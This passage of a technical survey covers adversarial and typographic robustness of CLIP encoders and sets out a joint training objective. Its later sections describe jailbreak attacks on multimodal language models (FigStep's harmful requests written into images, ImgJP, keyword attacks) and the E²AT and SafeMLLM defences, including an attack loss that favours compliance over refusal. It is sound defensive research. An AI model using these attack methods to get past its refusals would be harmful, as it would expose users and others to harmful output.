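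An obvious alternative to a joint objective is to take an encoder that already resists pixel attacks, such as FARE or ΔCLIP, and switch off its text heads. No published work seems to have tried this, and the 2026 audit masked heads only in standard CLIP. It would be easy to try, because the July search could find the text heads in less than a minute, even if adversarial training has changed which heads carry text.

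The main risk is that the change weakens the pixel robustness. Let $f(x)$ be the robust encoder's vector for an image $x$, and $c(x)$ the part that comes from the text heads. As a simplification, suppose that removing these heads just subtracts their part, leaving $g(x)=f(x)-c(x)$. For a perturbed image $z$,

$$\|g(z)-g(x)\|\;\le\;\|f(z)-f(x)\|+\|c(z)-c(x)\|.$$

Adversarial training keeps the first term on the right small but doesn't directly limit the second. Suppose a perturbation changes the correct class's score by −3 through the other heads and by +3 through the text heads. The full encoder's score doesn't change, but the score without the text heads falls by 3. If the text heads' output is stable under perturbations, removing them loses little robustness.

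The order of the steps could be reversed to avoid this problem. One would first switch off the text heads in ordinary CLIP, then run FARE with those heads still off and use the altered CLIP's vectors as the target:

$$\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\big\|g_\theta(z)-g_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $g_0$ is CLIP without its text heads and $g_\theta$ is the encoder in training. FARE tends to preserve the original encoder's response to written words, which would become an advantage with this target. Training would use only pixel perturbations, so this is still not a joint objective, and it would take about as much compute as FARE. However, the remaining heads could learn to carry text during training, because the loss does not directly penalise this on images with misleading words.

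Neither version would repair FARE's weaker object recognition. Once the word has no influence, accuracy is unlikely to rise much above the encoder's accuracy on the same photographs with blank notes. ΔCLIP or AdvXLCLIP would be a better starting point because they recognise more objects. Both also read text well, so they could lose more reading ability than FARE.

The combination makes the most sense for a zero-shot classifier that doesn't need to read. For a multimodal language model, the RIO-Bench results suggest that removing heads would add little typographic robustness and that QuISE would be a more promising addition. QuISE could run alongside a pixel-robust encoder in the model, but its text detector would need separate protection against pixel attacks.

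The advantage of a joint objective over these combinations of separate defences is that it can train on images that contain both a misleading word and a perturbation computed with that word in place. The combinations never train on such images, so tests of them have to include some, with the pixel attack computed on the final model after the heads are removed. If a combination withstands these attacks, a joint objective would need to be more accurate or preserve more reading ability to justify the extra training.

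## Training one classifier against several kinds of perturbation: Tramèr and Boneh

A joint objective trains one model against pixel perturbations and misleading words at the same time. Researchers have tried this on ordinary image classifiers with other pairs of attacks. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple statistical model, no classifier can resist both of the small perturbations they studied. The conflict was milder on real images, where a model trained against several attacks usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained against each attack alone. Their proof can be adapted to misleading text, but the result depends on whether photographs contain any evidence that survives both attacks.

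### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Let $R(f;S)$ be the share of images on which some perturbation in the set $S$ makes the classifier $f$ wrong. For two sets there are two natural summaries:

$$R_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac12\big(R(f;S_1)+R(f;S_2)\big),\qquad R_{\text{max}}=R(f;S_1\cup S_2).$$

If a model fails on 30% of images under the first attack and 40% under the second, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is 35%. $R_{\text{max}}$ is the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds, so it lies between 40% and 70%, depending on how many images fail under both. In the rest of this section, union accuracy means $1-R_{\text{max}}$.

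Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if every classifier has an $R_{\text{avg}}$ of at least one divided by the number of classes. With two equally common classes, that minimum is 50%, the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer. With 100 classes it is only 1%, so the definition is really only meaningful for two classes, the case their theorems cover.

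Tramèr and Boneh's model task has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and $d+1$ features. One strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$. The other $d$ features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting $y$, but the sum of all $d$ can be very reliable.

The first attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which resembles faint noise over a whole image. The second may change the features by up to 2 in total and can put the whole change into one feature. By the theorem, these two attacks are mutually exclusive.

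The proof needs only one perturbation of each kind. The first attacker shifts every weak feature by $-2y\eta$, which moves its mean from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, and leaves the strong feature $x_0$ alone. The second attacker reverses $x_0$, a change of exactly 2, and leaves the weak features alone. An input of class $+1$ after the first attack then has exactly the same distribution as an input of class $-1$ after the second. In both, the weak features point to $-1$ and $x_0$ usually points to $+1$. Because the correct answers are opposite, a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%, and a stronger attack of either kind can only lower the total.

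A second theorem gives nearly the same result for noise combined with small rotations and shifts. Moving the picture hides the strong feature in one of $N$ possible places among the weak ones, which makes the average error at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$. Tramèr and Boneh point out that real images are much more complicated than this model, so the theorems don't show the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

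### The MAX and AVG losses

Adversarial training needs a rule for handling several attacks at once. For $n$ attack sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two:

$$L_{\text{AVG}}=\sum_i\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{z\in S_k(x_i)}L(\theta;z,y_i),\qquad L_{\text{MAX}}=\sum_i\max_{k}\max_{z\in S_k(x_i)}L(\theta;z,y_i).$$

AVG trains on every attacked version of each image, while MAX trains only on the version with the highest loss. The next table gives union accuracy in per cent. The "ceiling" is the lowest accuracy that any separately trained model reached on its own attack, so a joint model with no trade-off could at best match it.

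| Dataset and attacks | Ceiling | AVG | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise and rotation | 91.4 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and rotation | 71.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two kinds of noise | 66.2 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| MNIST, three kinds of noise | 71.8 | 49.9 | 52.4 |

In the first three rows, MAX falls 5 to 8 points short of the ceiling. That gap is modest, since training on only one kind of perturbation can do far worse. The CIFAR-10 model trained only on per-pixel noise had a union accuracy of 8.7% once rotations were allowed. Joint training also barely reduced clean accuracy. With two kinds of noise, the MAX model scored 91.2% on clean images, and the two separately trained models scored 92.0% and 90.8%.

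The last row has a different cause. On MNIST, whose images are mostly black, the models learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This blocks faint noise but also makes the gradient zero, so the gradient attacks used in training found few errors and the loss was low. Attacks that need no gradient then fooled the models. Any joint objective has this problem if one of its training attacks is too weak, and a text attack that draws random words could easily be.

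The models trained with both CIFAR-10 strategies reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks. More varied training data might therefore help, but Tramèr and Boneh did not test this.

### The combined attack

MAX targets the worst case most directly, but it does not always produce the best model. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, attribute this to its search method, which runs each attack separately to completion and compares only the final results.

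Their alternative, multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation. At each step it tries one move of each kind from the current perturbation $\delta$, trims each result to its own budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

$$\delta_k=P_k\big(\delta+v_k(\delta)\big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\arg\max_{\delta_k}L(\theta;x+\delta_k,y).$$

Here $v_k$ is the best small step for attack $k$, and $P_k$ is the trimming operation. The search can switch between kinds of noise as it goes.

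The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Each kind of noise is limited by a different measure: the largest change to any single value ($\ell_\infty$), the Euclidean length of the change ($\ell_2$), or the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$).

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
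| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Combined attack | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Training on the combined attack lowers $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by less than 3 points compared with training on the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone. Much of the trade-off under AVG and MAX therefore came from imperfect training rather than a true conflict between the attacks. AVG beat MAX here, but on MNIST MAX beat AVG by 42.1% to 34.9%, so neither is reliably better.

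This method does not transfer directly to written words, because it relies on every attack being a small step from the current image, and adding a word to a photograph is not a small step.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 has improved

Training against one kind of noise still gives poor protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that ten models from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, scored an average of 23.5 points lower on their worst kind of noise than on $\ell_\infty$ noise alone.

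The trade-off also persists. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with standard gradient descent. Adding $\ell_1$ noise to the training raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 40.4% and did not reduce clean accuracy, but it lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy from 45.8% to 40.8%. This five-point loss is about the same size as in 2019.

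Routing images to different parts of a network helps a little. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one model against $\ell_1$ noise and one against $\ell_\infty$ noise, then find a curve of intermediate weights between them along which the models stay robust. They take four models from this curve, copy a few of their most sensitive layers into one network as "experts", and add a small router that selects an expert for each image. Union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.9% and 37.5% for the better of two earlier methods. One of those two was the combined attack of Maini and colleagues, which is still a competitive baseline six years later.

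Researchers have made more progress on reducing computation. AVG and MAX run every attack at every step, so their training time grows with the number of attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models against 21 attacks, including blur, fog and colour changes, but ran only one attack per step. Their method favours attacks whose recent use lowered the losses most. On CIFAR-10 it reached an average robust accuracy of 51.8% in a twentieth of the time AVG took to reach 51.5%. Picking the attack at random reached 51.4%, so most of the saving comes from running one attack per step rather than from the selection rule.

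The same experiments suggest the order of training matters. The researchers started from an $\ell_\infty$-robust model and fine-tuned it on one attack at a time. Training on noise improved resistance to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced resistance to noise. This asymmetry is probably due in part to the starting model, which already had a lot of noise robustness to lose.

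Fine-tuning can also work when both attacks stay in the training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) paired $\ell_\infty$ noise with StAdv, an attack that slightly warps the image:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | Warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise only | 85.9 | 51.4 | 14.9 | – |
| AVG | 86.4 | 30.1 | 54.4 | 28.0 |
| MAX | 82.6 | 45.0 | 53.7 | 40.8 |
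| ℓ∞ only, then 10 epochs of MAX | 81.6 | 44.1 | 57.4 | 41.6 |

Even counting its first stage, the last model took about half as long to train as the MAX model, and it did slightly better. For CLIP, this suggests starting from an encoder that already resists pixel attacks and adding misleading words later, while keeping the pixel attack in the loss.

### Noise and colour changes

Words differ from pixel noise much more than one kind of noise differs from another. Among these experiments, the closest parallel is in *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026), which combines noise with large colour changes and also gives a geometric reason to expect a conflict.

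Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation of limited Euclidean length, the worst increase in loss is proportional to the length of $g$, so a noise-resistant model needs a short $g$. A model that ignores small colour changes needs a $g$ perpendicular to every colour direction. But the model also has to respond to the object, so $g$ must have a product of at least $C$ with some useful direction $u$. If $V$ is the space of colour directions, the shortest possible gradients are

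$$\frac{C}{\|u\|}\ \text{ without the colour requirement},\qquad \frac{C}{\operatorname{dist}(u,V)}\ \text{ with it}.$$

The second is longer unless $u$ is perpendicular to $V$. For example, take $V$ as the horizontal axis and $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The length of the shortest gradient grows from $C$ to $1.25C$, so the model becomes 25% more sensitive to noise. With $u=(0.1,\,0.995)$, it grows by only 0.5%. The theorem therefore proves that there is a trade-off under its assumptions, but the trade-off may be negligible. The theorem also covers only small changes, and adding a written word is not a small change.

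The experiments showed a large trade-off between robustness to different attacks. On CIFAR-100, a standard network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise scored 25.5% against that noise. Training on the average over all the attacks gave 7.3% on noise and 30.3% on ACE, one of the colour attacks. *RAMP* (2024), which adds a loss term that pulls the model's predictions under one kind of noise towards those under another, scored 25.5% on noise but only 2.9% on ACE.

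TaFD predicts the kind of attack from the image's frequencies, then sends the image through layers specialised for that kind. It scored 13.6% on noise and 37.4% on ACE. Xie and colleagues describe this as the most balanced result, but it loses almost half of the noise accuracy. Its lead in average accuracy, 31.9% against 25.6%, also depends on the choice of tests, because five of the seven attacks in the average change colours. The trade-off depends on the architecture too. On CIFAR-10, with a network that includes transformer layers, TaFD beat simple averaging on noise (40.8% against 38.9%) as well as ACE (52.6% against 35.9%).

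Large letters are easy to detect, so a router could send images with writing to a typographic defence and all others to a pixel-robust encoder. If the router uses only one path per image, neither path is suited to an image with both a misleading word and a perturbation. An attacker could also add a harmless word to a perturbed image to steer it away from the pixel-robust encoder.

### A worked example with object cues and a text cue

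None of the attacks in these experiments adds writing to an image, but Tramèr and Boneh's construction can be adapted to illustrate how pixel robustness and typographic robustness could conflict. The adaptation below is an analogy and doesn't prove anything about CLIP.

Suppose a classifier must distinguish dogs ($y=+1$) from cats ($y=-1$). Each photograph has 100 weak object cues, such as patches of fur texture, each with mean $0.2y$ and variance 1. Each photograph also has one text cue, a caption or name tag in the picture that names the right animal 95% of the time.

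For a dog, the sum of the object cues has mean $100\times0.2=20$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{100}=10$. The classifier answers correctly when the sum is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pixel attacker who shifts every cue by 0.4 against the true class lowers the mean from 20 to −20 and accuracy to 2.3%. Each shift is small compared with the cue's standard deviation of 1, but the 100 shifts add up to 40.

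This shift does not change the text cue, so a classifier that uses only that cue keeps its 95% accuracy, but a false label reduces its accuracy to zero.

Ordinary training would use both kinds of cue, because together they are more accurate. The best rule on clean images adds them up in proportion to the evidence they give:

$$0.4\sum_{i=1}^{100}x_i+2.94\,x_0>0\;\Rightarrow\;\text{dog},\qquad 2.94=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}.$$

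| Classifier | Clean | Object cues shifted | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object cues only | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.7 |
| Text cue only | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Best combination on clean images | 99.2 | 9.8 | 89.7 |

No other way of combining these cues would solve the problem. A dog photograph with shifted object cues has cat-like fur and, usually, the word "dog", so it looks exactly like a cat photograph whose tag has been swapped. Joint training can lower the loss on one only by raising it on the other, and a classifier's average accuracy across the two can't exceed 50%, which it can get by always answering "dog".

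### Object shape could break the analogy

The example has no cue that survives both attacks. Suppose each photograph also has a shape cue, such as the outline of the head, that is right 90% of the time and that neither attack can change. A classifier that uses only this cue scores 90% on clean images, under either attack, and with both attacks in the same image, so the impossibility result no longer applies. Its clean accuracy is about 9 points lower than that of the best combination of cues, so the trade-off is between joint robustness and clean accuracy, not between robustness to one attack and robustness to the other.

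Real photographs probably contain evidence that survives both attacks, since a person can still recognise a dog with a note on its collar and a little noise over the picture. Models can also use evidence that survives only one. ΔCLIP stays fairly accurate under pixel attacks on ImageNet photographs, few of which are likely to have a label naming the object, and added words have little effect on the model that Cao and colleagues trained on text-free images. It is unknown whether the two models rely on the same features, and a large word could still outweigh a feature that resists noise.

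The example also gives text too large a role. Most photographs of objects have no name tag, so a model can't rely on reading to resist pixel attacks in general. Pixel attacks can also disrupt reading, which makes the text cue less secure than it is in the example.

If a jointly trained encoder relies on shape, it should keep most of its accuracy on photographs without fine texture or text, and lose accuracy when the outline is hidden. If the conflict in the example occurs in practice, adding a text term to the training objective should lower pixel robustness most on photographs with visible, correct writing.

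### A joint objective for CLIP

Let $x$ be a photograph without text, $f_0$ the original encoder and $f_\theta$ the encoder in training. As before, $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of images within the pixel budget, and $\mathcal T(x,t,s)$ is the photograph with the misleading word $t$ in style and position $s$. Three terms measure how far the new encoder is from the target on clean, perturbed and labelled images:

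$$C(x)=\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

$$P(x)=\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

$$T(x)=\max_{(t,s)\in A(x)}\|f_\theta(\mathcal T(x,t,s))-f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

Here $T(x)$ is a number, the loss under the worst word, whereas in the first section it was a set. The set $A(x)$ is a sample of words and placements, and the program tries each one. Because the program chooses the worst one, this is adversarial training, unlike PAINT and Defense-Prefix.

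The simplest joint objective is a weighted sum over the training photographs:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\lambda_C\,C(x_i)+\lambda_P\,P(x_i)+\lambda_T\,T(x_i)\Big].$$

A version with labels would replace each squared distance with TeCoA's classification loss and keep the true class $y_i$ in all three terms.

Training on this sum never combines a word and a perturbation in the same image. To cover that case, the program can pick the worst word first and then run PGD on the result. With eight candidate words and ten PGD steps, each update takes about 19 passes through the encoder, compared with 11 for FARE. Running PGD separately on all eight words would take 81 passes.

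### How AVG and MAX weight the terms

AVG sets $\lambda_P=\lambda_T=\tfrac12$ for every photograph. MAX replaces the last two terms with $\max(P(x_i),T(x_i))$, so for each photograph the larger term gets a weight of 1 and the smaller one gets 0. Both can keep the clean term, which limits the encoder's loss of ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a photograph has $P=4$ and $T=1$. AVG gives the two terms equal weight, while MAX trains only on the pixel attack until $P$ drops below 1. If the encoder can't get $P$ below 2, MAX never trains on the word, even though a distance of 1 may be enough for the word to change the label. $P$ and $T$ are distances, not error rates, so the larger one is not always more harmful.

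By contrast, a model trained with AVG can lower its loss by improving on the easier attack while doing poorly on the harder one. This happened in the warping experiment, where accuracy on noise was 15 points lower with AVG than with MAX. Dividing $P$ and $T$ by their average values for the original encoder would put them on a similar scale. Researchers could then choose the weights that maximize either the lower of the two accuracies on validation images or the accuracy on images with both attacks.

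### Why the target has to come from the text-free photograph

For a photograph $x'$ that already contains a misleading word, FARE's target is $f_0(x')$, which preserves the word's influence.

Adding a text term without changing this target would set two parts of the loss against each other. One would pull the vector for $x'$ towards $a=f_0(x')$ and the other towards $b=f_0(x)$. With equal weights,

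$$\arg\min_v\;\|v-a\|_2^2+\|v-b\|_2^2=\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Assume that scores change linearly between the vectors $a$ and $b$. If "iPod" leads "apple" by 4 points at $a$, and "apple" leads by 3 at $b$, then "iPod" still leads by half a point at the midpoint. Every version of the photograph therefore needs the same target, $f_0(x)$, whether or not it contains a word or a perturbation.

With that change, the bound proved by Schlarmann and colleagues guarantees that the label stays the same if the new vector differs from $f_0(x)$ by at most a fraction $r$ of the length of $f_0(x)$ for every allowed word and perturbation, and the correct class led by more than $4r$ in cosine similarity on the text-free photograph. With a lead of 0.04, the guarantee holds only if the error stays below 1% of that length. This is demanding, and training can check it only for the words and perturbations it tries.

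The method needs photographs without text. Many web images contain some, and if one were used as $x$, its target would still reflect the original writing while the loss penalised the influence of the added word. The encoder might then learn to ignore only text in the pasting program's fonts, rather than misleading words in general. Filtering with a text detector, as Cao and colleagues did, would remove most of these images. Using varied fonts, handwriting and photographed notes for the added words would reduce the remaining risk.

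### Keeping useful reading

The text term, taken to its limit, makes reading impossible. If the encoder gives a photograph the same vector whether the note reads "cat", "lunch" or nothing, no later component can recover the word from that vector. A lower weight $\lambda_T$ would preserve some reading ability, but only by letting the word affect the vector to some degree.

A second output avoids this. The encoder could produce the object vector $f_\theta$ and a separate reading vector $h_\theta$, trained with

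$$\lambda_R\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x')}\|h_\theta(z)-f_0(x')\|_2^2,\qquad x'=\mathcal T(x,t,s).$$

FARE's original target suits the reading vector $h_\theta$, because that vector should retain the word. An application that labels objects would use $f_\theta$, and one that searches for signs or packaging would use $h_\theta$. The reading vector would resist pixel perturbations but remain vulnerable to misleading words, so the application must not use it to name objects.

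Multimodal language models need a different solution, because LLaVA uses the outputs for individual patches, which neither loss controls directly. The model could be trained on two questions about the same attacked photograph. If the photograph shows a dog with a note reading "cat", the correct answer to "Which animal is this?" is "dog", and the correct answer to "What is written on the note?" is "cat". Using LLaVA's instruction-tuning loss for both questions, with pixel perturbations computed for each, would penalise the model for naming the animal from the note and for failing to read the note.

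This works only when the question makes clear whether the answer should come from the object or the writing. It can't help with a false price on a menu, because a model that reports that price has read the image correctly.

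## Joint training in practice: E²AT and SafeMLLM

No published study seems to have trained one image encoder on both pixel perturbations and misleading words in images, then tested it on both. The nearest attempts are E²AT and SafeMLLM, two defences from 2025 that train multimodal language models to refuse harmful requests even when attacked. Both lower the success rate of attacks that alter images or put harmful text in them, in some tests to zero. But refusing a request is a different task from naming an object, and neither method trains on images with misleading labels.

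### One attack in training, or both only in testing

In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP with two loss terms but only one attack, on pixels, so their method is further from a joint objective than its title suggests. The first term is FARE's loss. The second matches the attacked image to its own caption and pushes it away from the most similar other caption in the batch. Like AdvFLYP's loss, this term may reward the encoder for reading text in images.

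The benchmark *REVAL* (2025) tests both attacks but does not train a defence. It found that multimodal language models lose accuracy under pixel perturbations and added text, but lose little under ordinary image corruption. InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B held up well against added text, but this robustness did not extend to pixel attacks. PGD attacks on the image encoder it shares with several other models severely lowered the group's accuracy, in some cases to below random guessing.

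### How E²AT trains on altered images and prompts

E²AT (efficient end-to-end adversarial training), also called ProEAT, defends against jailbreaks, the category of attack that includes HADES. It trains the language model and the projector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into input for the language model. The image encoder itself stays unchanged.

Each harmful training example contains two perturbations. PGD alters an ImageNet photograph by up to 8/255, and a second search finds a string of text to add to the written request. Both searches try to make the model comply. Let $x+\delta$ be the altered image, $q'$ the altered request and $r$ a refusal. For an ordinary image $x$ with a harmless question $u$, let $a$ be the correct answer. The two main losses are

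$$L_{\text{refuse}}=-\log p(r\mid x+\delta,\,q'),\qquad L_{\text{normal}}=-\log p(a\mid x,\,u).$$

E²AT keeps a running average of each loss, $M_{\text{refuse}}$ and $M_{\text{normal}}$, and gives more weight to the larger one:

$$W_{\text{refuse}}=\frac{M_{\text{refuse}}}{M_{\text{refuse}}+M_{\text{normal}}},\qquad W_{\text{normal}}=1-W_{\text{refuse}}.$$

If the averages are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, within limits the developers set. These weights balance refusals against ordinary answers, not one attack against the other. Both perturbations are in the same example, so the model trains directly on the combination.

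Judging by their formulas, two further terms probably do less than intended. One subtracts a reference model's loss from each of the trained model's losses, which is meant to keep the two models' behaviour similar. But if the reference model is fixed, its losses are constants, and subtracting them doesn't change the term's gradient. The term then just makes every training step somewhat larger.

The other term trains the projector $F$ to give an altered image the same output as the clean one:

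$$L_{\text{projector}}=\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2^2.$$

FARE compares the new encoder's outputs with those of a frozen original, but here the projector being trained produces both sides of the comparison. Halving all the projector's outputs would cut this loss to a quarter without making the model more robust. Only the loss on ordinary questions discourages such shortcuts.

### E²AT's results on images that contain text

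The developers trained on 520 harmful questions and tested three models on JailBreakV-28K, a collection of 28,000 jailbreak attempts. Two of its attack types put text in the image. FigStep writes the harmful request on a plain background, and the query-relevant attack adds harmful keywords to a generated picture. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded (lower is better) and the percentage accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary questions about images.

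| Model | FigStep, before | FigStep, after | Keywords, before | Keywords, after | LLaVA-Bench, before | LLaVA-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36 | 18 | 32 | 0 | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| Bunny 4B | 42 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32 | 14 | 31 | 3 | 65.0 | 61.5 |

On LLaVA, the gains were larger on prompts without text in the image. Training reduced attack success rates on these prompts from between 25% and 69% to at most 8%.

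FARE protected LLaVA and Bunny much less, and FigStep still succeeded in 34% and 38% of cases. On mPLUG-Owl2, FARE lowered FigStep's success rate to 4%, below E²AT's 14%, but also reduced LLaVA-Bench accuracy to 58.4%. A reduced ability to read text in images could explain part of the drop in FigStep's success, as it could for the pixel-robust encoders tested on HADES.

VLGuard, a safety fine-tuning method with no adversarial training, completely stopped both text-in-image attacks on LLaVA. These attacks are therefore not a good test of whether adversarial training is necessary.

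The main evidence on altered pixels comes from a separate test with 100 attempts per attack. A jailbreak that alters both the image and the prompt succeeded 68 times on the original LLaVA and twice on the trained one. Successes for two attacks that alter only the prompt fell from 98 and 100 to 8 each. Pixel robustness requires a model to answer ordinary questions correctly when the pixels are under attack, and the developers do not report whether the trained models do.

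### Different pixel budgets

The developers also trained LLaVA with three pixel budgets. The budgets apply to the training images, while the two test attacks add only text. All results are percentages.

| Training budget | FigStep success | Keyword success | LLaVA-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 23 | 25 | 52.9 |
| 8/255 | 4 | 16 | 57.7 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 14 | 52.4 |

Training on larger pixel perturbations appears to protect against text in images, but a simpler explanation is that stronger attacks during training make the model refuse more readily. The letter shapes in the 16/255 attacks on Δ²LLaVA may not be evidence of real protection in E²AT, because Δ²LLaVA has a pixel-robust encoder and E²AT uses ordinary ones.

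The figures are also too inconsistent to establish a trend. E²AT reports three sets of results for what appears to be the same LLaVA model, trained at 8/255 with the same two searches and scoring 57.7% on LLaVA-Bench. FigStep's success rate is 18%, 4% and 7% across the three sets, and the keyword attack's is 0%, 16% and 27%. The 27% is only five points below the undefended model's rate.

Bunny's results have a similar problem. Its attack success rates of zero in the main comparison match those after two or three passes through the training data. But its accuracy of 54.7% matches the first pass, when FigStep still succeeded in 17% of cases. After two passes, accuracy was 52.7%, so the loss on ordinary questions was nearly three points instead of less than one.

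Another experiment on Bunny comes closest to comparing joint training with training on a single attack. With one pass through the data, training on either altered images or altered prompts alone reduced FigStep's success rate from 42% to 14%, while training on both reduced it to 23%. A version with a longer prompt search and a shorter pixel search reduced the rate to zero, but scored only 48.6% on LLaVA-Bench. The improvement against text in images therefore doesn't depend on training with pixel perturbations. It may come mostly from training the model to refuse, which all these versions do.

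### SafeMLLM: perturbing internal vectors instead of pixels

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMLLM. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector before processing it, and SafeMLLM's attack step works on such vectors instead of altering images or words. It inserts eight adjustable vectors before the harmful request, where the image would normally go, and eight after it, to stand in for added text. It then adjusts these vectors in 40 steps.

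Let $q$ be the harmful request, $P$ the inserted vectors, $c$ the opening of a compliant answer and $r$ a refusal. The attack minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log p(c\mid P,q)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(c\mid P,q)}{p(r\mid P,q)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the preference losses and $\lambda=0.1$. The first term makes compliance more likely, and the second makes it more likely relative to refusal. Training then holds $P$ fixed and minimises the same expression with $c$ and $r$ swapped, plus the usual loss on harmless questions about real images:

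$$L_{\text{train}}=-\log p(r\mid P,q)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(r\mid P,q)}{p(c\mid P,q)}\right)-\log p(a\mid x,u).$$

Training updates the language model and the component that connects it to the image encoder but leaves the encoder frozen. It uses 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless image-question pairs, and takes about four hours on one graphics card.

Yin and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. The table gives average attack success rates (%) for the two LLaVA models. CAT is an earlier method that adversarially trains only the language model, on text, before it is connected to the image encoder.

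| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image (ImgJP) | 67.0 | 62.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Altered image (VAA) | 48.8 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Request written in the image (FigStep) | 43.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Keywords in the image (MM-SafetyBench) | 25.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

VLGuard protects LLaVA against text in images but barely against ImgJP, while SafeMLLM protects it against all four attacks. After SafeMLLM training, no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time on any of the six models.

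The first two attacks place no limit on how much the image may change, so they are not pixel perturbations in the usual sense. They are stronger in that respect than an attack at 4/255, but weaker in another, because one altered image has to work for many different requests. ImgJP computes its image from 25 requests and then uses it on 100 others.

Training mostly preserved the models' ordinary performance. On MM-Vet, a set of 217 questions about images, LLaVA 7B scored 32.2 before training and 32.5 after, and its score for reading text went from 24.0 to 24.1. Some other models became worse at reading. InstructBLIP 7B fell from 22.6 to 13.5 on the reading questions and MiniGPT-4 13B from 14.2 to 9.3, although neither model's total score changed by more than two points.

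### Why refusing is easier than recognising

These successes seem to contradict Malik and colleagues, who found that adversarial training of LLaVA with an ordinary encoder made its answers worse on both clean and attacked images. The results probably differ because refusing a harmful request is correct whatever the image shows, so a language model can do it without identifying what is in the image. But it can't correctly name two different objects if its frozen encoder represents them the same way.

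In the ImgJP and VAA tests, the harmful request is in the prompt. A model could resist both attacks by giving the image less weight whenever a request is harmful. The CAT results fit this explanation, since training on text alone reduced ImgJP's success rate on LLaVA from 67% to 6.5%.

Yin and colleagues also tried training with real images, replacing the first eight inserted vectors with an image whose pixels the attack could alter. On LLaVA 7B, the ImgJP attack then succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 6% for standard SafeMLLM, and on the 13B model both versions reduced it to zero. Each training step took four to seven times as long. Perturbing pixels in training therefore added almost no benefit for refusals, though a model that has to recognise objects under attack probably needs it.

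A model can also have a high refusal rate but be useless for ordinary questions. When Yin and colleagues removed the loss on harmless questions, InstructBLIP 13B's answers to ordinary questions fell from 7.3 to 2.0 on a ten-point quality scale. One model trained this way refused to say how many sinks a bathroom had. E²AT had a milder version of the problem. Training LLaVA with one fixed refusal sentence instead of varied ones lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 50.5%, because it began to refuse legitimate requests.

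A robust encoder can also reduce harmful answers without training on refusals. Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA models with pixel-robust encoders produced much less toxic text when attackers altered the image to provoke it.

### Harmful text and misleading labels

FigStep is a harder test of refusal than ImgJP because the harmful request appears only in the image. SafeMLLM blocked FigStep attacks on LLaVA without making LLaVA worse at reading, so the model can apparently read the request and still refuse it. A misleading label, such as a note reading "cat" on a dog, contains no request to refuse. The model can read the label, but it must still name the object correctly.

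The E²AT and SafeMLLM losses reflect this difference. Both penalise the model for complying with harmful requests and for answering ordinary questions wrongly. Neither penalises it for calling the dog a cat unless the ordinary training data include such a picture.

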